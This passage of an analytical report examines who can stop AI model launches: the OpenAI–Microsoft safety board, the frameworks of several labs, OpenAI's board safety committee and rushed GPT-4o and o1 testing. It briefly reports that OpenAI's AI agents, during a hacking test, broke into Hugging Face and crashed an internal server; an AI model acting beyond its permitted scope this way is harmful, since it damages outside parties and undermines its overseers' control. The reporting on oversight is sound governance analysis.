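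Lokmat Times reports that OpenAI also warned Microsoft informally to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead anyway, which broke no rule because the warning was only advice from one company to another. But Microsoft's choice suggests that a DSB decision against the launch would have been hard to enforce if the company had been determined to proceed.

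No executive had authority over both OpenAI and Microsoft and could settle a dispute about a launch, as a chief executive can within a single company. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, handled difficult decisions at Microsoft, while OpenAI's executives answered to OpenAI's directors. The two companies could resolve a disagreement only by negotiating, and each wanted things from the other besides safety.

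Separate reviews can also make a joint one feel less necessary. Microsoft ran its own product checks, and staff who had completed them may have thought a small test was safe enough. In its account of the Bing Chat launch, Microsoft describes real precautions, including several rounds of testing, a gradual release and limits on conversation length, but does not mention that GPT-4 had already reached users in India.

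The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo exposed a weakness unrelated to Microsoft. OpenAI was releasing its own model, and the disagreement was about whether the rules applied to it. Even without a defiant partner, a company can bypass the rules if an executive can decide that a model is exempt and the people who might object hear only that the lawyers agree.

The directors could have imposed consequences, at least on OpenAI's side, but only if they knew what had happened, and they usually depended on Altman to tell them. A rule requiring the DSB to notify them whenever a model reached the public without DSB approval would have removed that dependence with almost no effort.

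The DSB was still of some use. It reviewed several models and, by Hagey's account, did not approve everything OpenAI submitted. The rule that GPT-4 needed approval also gave people a standard for recognising a breach. Without that rule, the test in India would have been an ordinary product experiment, and the employee who told McCauley about it might have seen nothing to report.

### Whether the board still exists

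It is unclear whether the DSB survived OpenAI and Microsoft's 2025 agreement, made when OpenAI reorganised and the two companies revised Microsoft's financial stake. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the DSB's procedures to evolve, and the board may have continued under different ones.

By then OpenAI had built its own system for overseeing launches. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) lists the SAG and a committee of directors that oversees major releases. That system can work without Microsoft's agreement, but its existence does not prove that the joint board no longer exists, because OpenAI could run its own reviews and still owe Microsoft a joint one.

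According to Piedmont Exedra, Toner was still concerned about the DSB's "fragility" when she gave her deposition. That may mean she believed the DSB still existed, but she had left OpenAI in November 2023 and had no obvious way of knowing.

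## What company safety frameworks say about who can stop a launch, 2023 to 2026

AI companies began to write public rules for their own launches in 2023, while OpenAI and Microsoft were reviewing models through their joint board. METR proposed such policies that year, and Anthropic introduced the first in September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the resulting policies and lists twelve companies that have published one.

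Each framework sets conditions for a launch, and most assign someone to decide whether a model has met them. Even a strict condition gives a safety team little power to stop a launch if an executive who wants to launch can decide that the model meets it.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be the latest published. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the chief executive, who makes the decision. The board of directors, which has a safety oversight committee, may reverse that decision. Safety staff write two documents for the SAG, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards and the remaining danger.

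In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Either arrangement would satisfy OpenAI's framework, because it does not assign the two documents to any particular team.

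OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has more control over how the company defines severe risks than over launches. It approves the *threat models*, the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, on which OpenAI bases its thresholds. Some launches never reach the group. A new version of a model needs a review only if it could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. A smaller model made from one that OpenAI has placed below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards.

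OpenAI set up the SAG in the first version of the framework, a "beta" from December 2023, to help its leadership and directors. The beta had a firmer launch rule, under which OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) noted. Testers were to score each model again with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI would not launch the model if that score was high.

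In 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and described repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed approach. The SAG now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The change makes technical sense because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in a test until somebody finds a way around the refusals, so it is better to test each safeguard by attacking it directly. But whether a risk is small enough is easier to dispute than whether a score is too high, and the chief executive settles the dispute. Fortune reported that experts were split over the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

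The framework is stricter for models at the Critical threshold, requiring OpenAI to halt their development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then it had described stricter security and monitoring for work on Astra in a blog post, but it is unclear whether those measures met the Critical standard.

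In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The company said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who makes launch decisions, so the chief executive still decides.

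### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

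The argument for the clause is that withholding a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But one careless release gives a second company a reason to relax its safeguards, and a third can then cite both as justification. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits this, but its safeguards could still be poor. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

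OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence about how those companies protect them. A competitor's release could therefore lead the SAG to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient, and the framework does not require a special announcement when that happens.

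### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Staff assess the company's models in a Risk Report, which the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive must both approve. The officer is the closest thing in any of these frameworks to a safety official who can refuse approval, but Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a senior executive, as Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder.

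In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. A critical outside review could embarrass executives who wanted to launch a model, but the reviewers could not block the launch.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

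Until February 2026 Anthropic had a much firmer rule. It grouped its safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of a higher level. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it acknowledged that the policy could require a pause in training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The May 2025 version, the last before the change, still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

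The old rule was useful to safety staff because a tester who showed that a model had crossed a threshold could point to a consequence the company had already promised in public. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and make the case to the US government for regulation.

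On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.0 drops the general commitment to stop. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with the Risk Reports. Each report estimates the overall risk and the *marginal risk*, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from everyone else's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic can use a report to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

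An appendix on competitors retains a narrower commitment. Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead over other developers, which is when a delay would harm the company least.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require government help, and federal action on AI safety had been slow. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to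 be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would undermine the purpose of the policy.

It also argued that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told TIME that month that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

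These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation drew nearer. If a company can drop a safety commitment when it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next one. Anthropic might reply that a promise it could not keep would have protected nobody. That is a better defence of removing the impossible security requirements than of removing the commitment to stop, which any company can carry out by itself.

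Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This is a particular problem for safety staff, who under the old policy had to show that a model had crossed a threshold. They now have to persuade two executives, who can weigh the same evidence differently, that the overall case for going ahead is too weak.

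OpenAI may relax its requirements because of a competitor, and when Anthropic assesses marginal risk, it counts only the risk it adds to that of its competitors. If several companies reach a dangerous level at about the same time, each could argue that its own model makes little difference because of the others. Anthropic's approval rule offers some protection against this, since the board and the trust would have to accept that argument.

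In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the view that Anthropic had given up on pausing. But the announcement came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included a section on the company's "voluntary actions". A voluntary pause depends on executives continuing to want it, and the old commitment was supposed to fix that weakness.

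Anthropic may add a rule on the pace of AI development. Its October roadmap suggests that policies against launching dangerous models may also need to address this pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's governance bodies

When Google DeepMind (2025) published the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it described an approval process for models that reach one of its capability thresholds. Staff prepare a *safety case*, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. General release goes ahead only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the safety case. This condition applies to general release, so it leaves more room for a limited release.

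The 2025 framework gave three examples of such bodies: two councils within Google DeepMind and one in the wider company. It did not specify which would handle a particular model or how its members would settle a disagreement. A safety researcher on the council handling a model might have real power over its launch, but outsiders could not tell from the framework whether any safety researcher had that power.

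Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is a looser version of OpenAI's competitor clause, which lists conditions.

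Google DeepMind released the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, with a new section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter about AI risk, describes the new version as an improvement overall, partly because of a higher security standard, but finds the governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. That criticism is fair for launches, because although requiring approval is stronger than requiring advice, its strength depends on who gives the approval and whom they answer to.

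### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in February 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI published a revised framework that August. Companies often change these documents, so some of the rules described here may be out of date.

Meta's conditions were among the bluntest. It would not release a model in its high-risk category and would stop developing one in its critical category. Research and product teams assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, with help from other reviewers where needed. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. The critical category covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a competitor had already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own did not meet that test.

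At Microsoft, staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance. In the recommendation, they had to argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates made the final decision. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The procedure was designed around recommendations in favour of a launch. Staff who thought a model was not ready could decline to make one, which might delay the launch, but nothing prevented an executive from asking someone else for a recommendation.

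xAI relied more on numbers. To be fit for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests in a set that it was supposed to refuse, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A numerical limit can help safety staff, since a failed test is hard to explain away. But the limit on dishonesty was very generous. xAI also planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, without clearly giving them authority over launches.

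### The rules side by side

| Company and version | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | If safeguards fall short | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | SAG | Chief executive or designate | Board of directors | No launch at High; development halts at Critical until a standard exists | Competitor releases a similar system without comparable safeguards |
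| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff, with some outside review | Staff, through the Risk Report | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Unclear, but board and trust must approve arguments based on competitors' risk | Risk Report must justify going ahead | Risk from competitors' models can count |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 procedure (latest version April 2026) | Staff | Staff, through the safety case | Corporate governance body | Unclear | No general release | Protections may depend on what other developers do |
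| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers | The same reviewers | Leadership team | Unclear | No release at high risk; development stops at critical | Critical category covers only what the model uniquely enables |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | Staff | Executives or delegates | Unclear | Pause | Benefits count against remaining risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Model fails numerical limits for deployment | Unclear |

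### Whether any safety team has a veto

None of these frameworks clearly gives the safety team a veto. At OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, safety staff advise the executives who make the decision. Google DeepMind's governance bodies can withhold approval, but they are not the safety team, although they may include some of its members. xAI's framework is too vague to give anyone a veto.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a safety team the power to stop a launch, but that power belongs to one senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Testers who all thought a model was unsafe would still have to convince that officer.

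There are reasonable arguments for leaving the decision to executives. They are responsible for the whole company, and they can weigh a model's dangers against its uses, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. People whose only job is to find dangers may keep asking for more tests indefinitely. A formal veto could also backfire if it led a chief executive to fill the safety team with people who would never use it. But executives are under the most pressure to launch on time, and they appoint many of the people who advise them, including the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

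OpenAI and Anthropic let employees report violations of their safety frameworks. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy that added ways to report violations and a way to ask informally about possible ones. These channels are much more useful when a company bypasses its safety team than when it overrules the team, since overruling may not break any rule.

Executives also play a large part in changing the rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for a launch. At Anthropic, under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

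Even a small amendment can affect a launch. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 protections. A security engineer who thought the company could not yet protect the model from its own staff could no longer cite a rule to support that objection. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and it may have been right about the risk, since insiders are very hard to stop.

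## OpenAI's board committee with authority to delay releases, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can hold back a launch that the chief executive wants. It is separate from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the chief executive. OpenAI's executives have less control over the SSC than over the company's safety framework, which they can rewrite. Since October 2025, the committee's powers have also been based on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

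### From advice to authority

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Its first four directors were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was in effect helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI also put five senior employees on the committee, including the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to review the company's safeguards within 90 days.

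Two more directors joined that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment, it mentioned that his team had found an automated way to get past the safeguards of language models. He therefore knew from experience how the protections described in a launch document can fail.

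The 90-day review ended with a recommendation for independent oversight, which the board adopted in September 2024. Altman left the committee and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Morris (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the change seemed to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

The SSC also gained authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as exercising this oversight "along with the full board". It was therefore unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a launch alone or needed the support of a board that still included Altman. The board had set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September, which might settle the question, but OpenAI had not published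 it two years later.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

Delaware and California became involved because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI needed both officials not to oppose its plan to restructure so that it could raise money more easily.

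OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under the plan that went ahead, the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and controls a new *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

OpenAI's 27 October 2025 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General contains the more detailed terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, which Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained as a condition of not objecting to the recapitalization.

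Under both agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model's risk is low enough for release under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It might halt a release over harm to users' mental health, for example, which Kolter counts among the committee's concerns.

California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt releases, because if every major launch needs approval, a launch has to wait until the directors decide, whereas a committee that can only halt releases has to notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which launches need approval. Under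 the memorandum, the right should be "consistent with current practice", but that practice is not public either.

As chair, Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees as an observer. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety and security.

On safety and security matters, the company's certificate of incorporation also requires its board to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors are therefore not supposed to count lost sales against a delay. The rule probably won't stop them from thinking about money, but anyone who argues for a delay can cite it if a colleague raises the cost.

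These terms give the SSC something close to a veto over management. Altman, as chief executive, has no stated right to override the SSC, whereas the SAG can only advise him. The SSC's power is less protected from the Foundation's full board, which created the committee and includes Altman.

### What a state could do about a breach

OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California unless the state's attorney general consents in writing. If OpenAI launched a model that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had halted, or kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, out of board meetings, California could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco to enforce the agreement. A voluntary safety promise is easier to withdraw, because a company can usually do so by publishing a new policy, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

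The memorandum sets no fine or other automatic penalty, and unless a judge issued an urgent order, the model might be in public use for months before a ruling. Still, executives would have to expect a lawsuit from a state government, which is a much bigger deterrent than criticism for breaking a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, quoted Jennings as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reserved all his other legal rights, and his agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

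OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how long in advance or require the state's consent. By contrast, OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to move either organisation's headquarters out of California. The memorandum provides that the SSC "will continue to have" its power to halt releases, so the state could argue that abolishing the power would be a breach even with notice. A court might have to decide how much OpenAI could weaken the committee short of abolishing that power.

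The attorneys general could also find it hard to detect a breach. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell California when the SSC halts a release, or when the company launches a model without the committee's approval. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not mention meetings with the SSC. Bonta's office could presumably ask for one, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

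Even good enforcement would protect only the committee's right to decide. If the SSC considered a dangerous model in good faith and cleared it, OpenAI would not have broken any of these terms. Neither agreement gives the state the power to approve launches itself.

### Dependence on management

OpenAI's leadership briefs the SSC on the safety tests for each major release, and its own staff run most of those tests. Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to live court coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026), while the committee consists of a few part-time directors. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the directors would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This gives employees a chance to raise concerns that executives have left out, though the directors still have to know what to ask.

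Kolter, the committee's chair, is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive. He would not have learned of the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India this way, because Altman did not tell the directors about it.

Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. That could include engineers who repeat important tests for the SSC or look for dangers that the company's staff have missed.

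There is little sign that the SSC has used this right. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny the SSC's role. But his answer gives little reason to think the Foundation was building its own capacity to check the company's tests.

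I think the committee's shortage of staff is a larger weakness than any gap in its legal powers, because directors with other jobs cannot properly examine the evidence on every major model by themselves.

An incident in the summer of 2026 raised the same concern about work done before a launch. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. The SSC's remit covers model development as well as release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. The company later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

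Outside organisations began on-site assessments at OpenAI in November 2026. Their findings could make the committee less dependent on management if it receives them directly.

### What Kolter would not say, and what he later said in court

A few days after OpenAI announced the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the SSC already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

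His refusal left critics with a reasonable complaint. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode who later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments might turn out to be "just the words on paper".

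Confidentiality may help employees speak more openly to directors, and announcing that a model has failed a security test could help an attacker. These reasons do not justify hiding the number of delays, which would reveal nothing about a particular fault.

Six months later, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript.

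Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has real influence. As an OpenAI director, he had some interest in showing that the company's oversight worked, but he was testifying under oath, and colleagues and documents could contradict his account. His testimony also answers part of Weissman's complaint by showing that the committee has done more than receive briefings. It does not establish whether the two formal delays came before or after the agreements with the states.

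The importance of those delays is harder to judge. The published accounts of his testimony do not identify the models, describe the faults or give the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot compare them with planned launch dates. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better safeguards.

Kolter also spoke of requests both times. Management may treat a request from the SSC as an order, and the lack of pushback suggests that management complied. But an executive can easily agree to a short delay, and doing so does not show what would happen if the committee tried to block a flagship model against Altman's wishes. The SSC later cleared GPT-6 Astra, and there is no public record of it blocking a model outright.

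### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The directors' independence is another difficulty. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board, including the three others who were on the SSC in 2024. One of those three, D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. The agreements gave the Foundation until late October to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

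On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its launch. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

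*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing may well have been convenient, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with a far less critical director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but called these figures rough statements of his own beliefs.

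Christiano added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment gives the SSC a second member who can question technical evidence in detail, which should make it harder for management to get a weak safety case past the committee. But if the three other members from 2024 remain on the SSC, directors who also sit on the company's board outnumber him and Kolter three to two.

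## Tests cut short and warnings overruled, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, two weeks before its board formed the Safety and Security Committee. The model worked with speech and images as well as text, and it was the first major launch to go through the beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. The beta required the model's risk to be no higher than "medium", and the launch date left the safety team very little time to run the tests needed to show this.

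### GPT-4o's week of testing

Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the date OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the Post's July 2024 report.

The Post put the testing time at one week. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) put it at nine days and cited a source who said staff worked 20 hours a day or more. The safety teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, despite objections from commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which was due to open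 on 14 May. The safety teams had no formal right to a delay, so they depended on Murati's support.

A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as they had the model. They had also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to study the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some of the model's audio and visual features for further safety work. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

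In April, the Preparedness team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because it let the company block the new version without moving the launch date. But it would help only if the alarming result arrived before 13 May and was clear enough to act on.

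According to Kahn and colleagues, the team had not finished or verified all its testing by launch day, but had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. This is hard to reconcile with the Preparedness team member's account, unless the team had run every test and was still checking the results. Nobody has reported that the safety team advised against the launch. OpenAI shortened the review, and Murati refused the request for more time, but the company did not bypass the review or overrule its conclusion.

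### The disputed persuasion score

After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. The researcher told coworkers that the risk might be "high", according to a source cited by Kahn and colleagues. A high score would have held up the release.

OpenAI replied that the later tests used a flawed method and that "medium" was the correct rating. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. This last argument is weak because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report it as a safety problem.

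OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gave the official results on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI had compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, measuring how far each moved people's opinions on political topics. The model was no more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it just inside the medium rating. The card does not discuss the higher ratings, so outsiders cannot check whether the method behind them was flawed. OpenAI may well be right that it was, since opinion experiments are sensitive to their design. But it had to settle the question when the model was already in public use and a "high" rating would have meant withdrawing a popular product.

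Some outside testing also came late. METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version. Other outside experts kept testing until late June, but focused on the voice features that OpenAI had not yet released.

The same finding would probably not delay a launch today. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It now relies on usage restrictions and investigations of influence campaigns, both of which deal with persuasion after a model is released.

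### Why testing is what shrinks

Safety testers can prepare in advance, but they cannot finish until engineers give them something close to the final model. If the launch date is fixed, any delay in delivering that model leaves them less time to test it.

Suppose engineers plan to deliver a model four weeks before launch, and safety tests take three weeks. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have one week left, even though nobody decided to cut testing. Skipping the other two weeks of tests won't visibly change the product at launch, but cutting training short would harm it.

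Testers can cope with having less time by automating their work, starting on an earlier version of the model, or leaving some tests and paperwork until after the launch. OpenAI did all three between 2024 and 2025, but each has drawbacks. For example, an earlier version may behave differently from the final one, and a test after the launch cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

OpenAI also rushed the launch of o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, though this time a rival's conference doesn't explain the hurry. It released a preview on 12 September 2024, while it was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted the model out almost as soon as engineers had trained it, largely to impress investors. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. According to the same source,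 the company overruled objections from many of Murati's teams, and engineers were still doing helpfulness and safety work that they would normally have finished before launch.

OpenAI answered with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said that o1's release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". The board resolution that set out the committee's authority to delay releases is dated three days after the launch, so the committee may not have had that power at launch. The evidence that OpenAI overruled a safety warning is thin, because it comes mainly from one anonymous source and the staff's objections were partly about whether o1 was good enough to be a product.

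### From months to days

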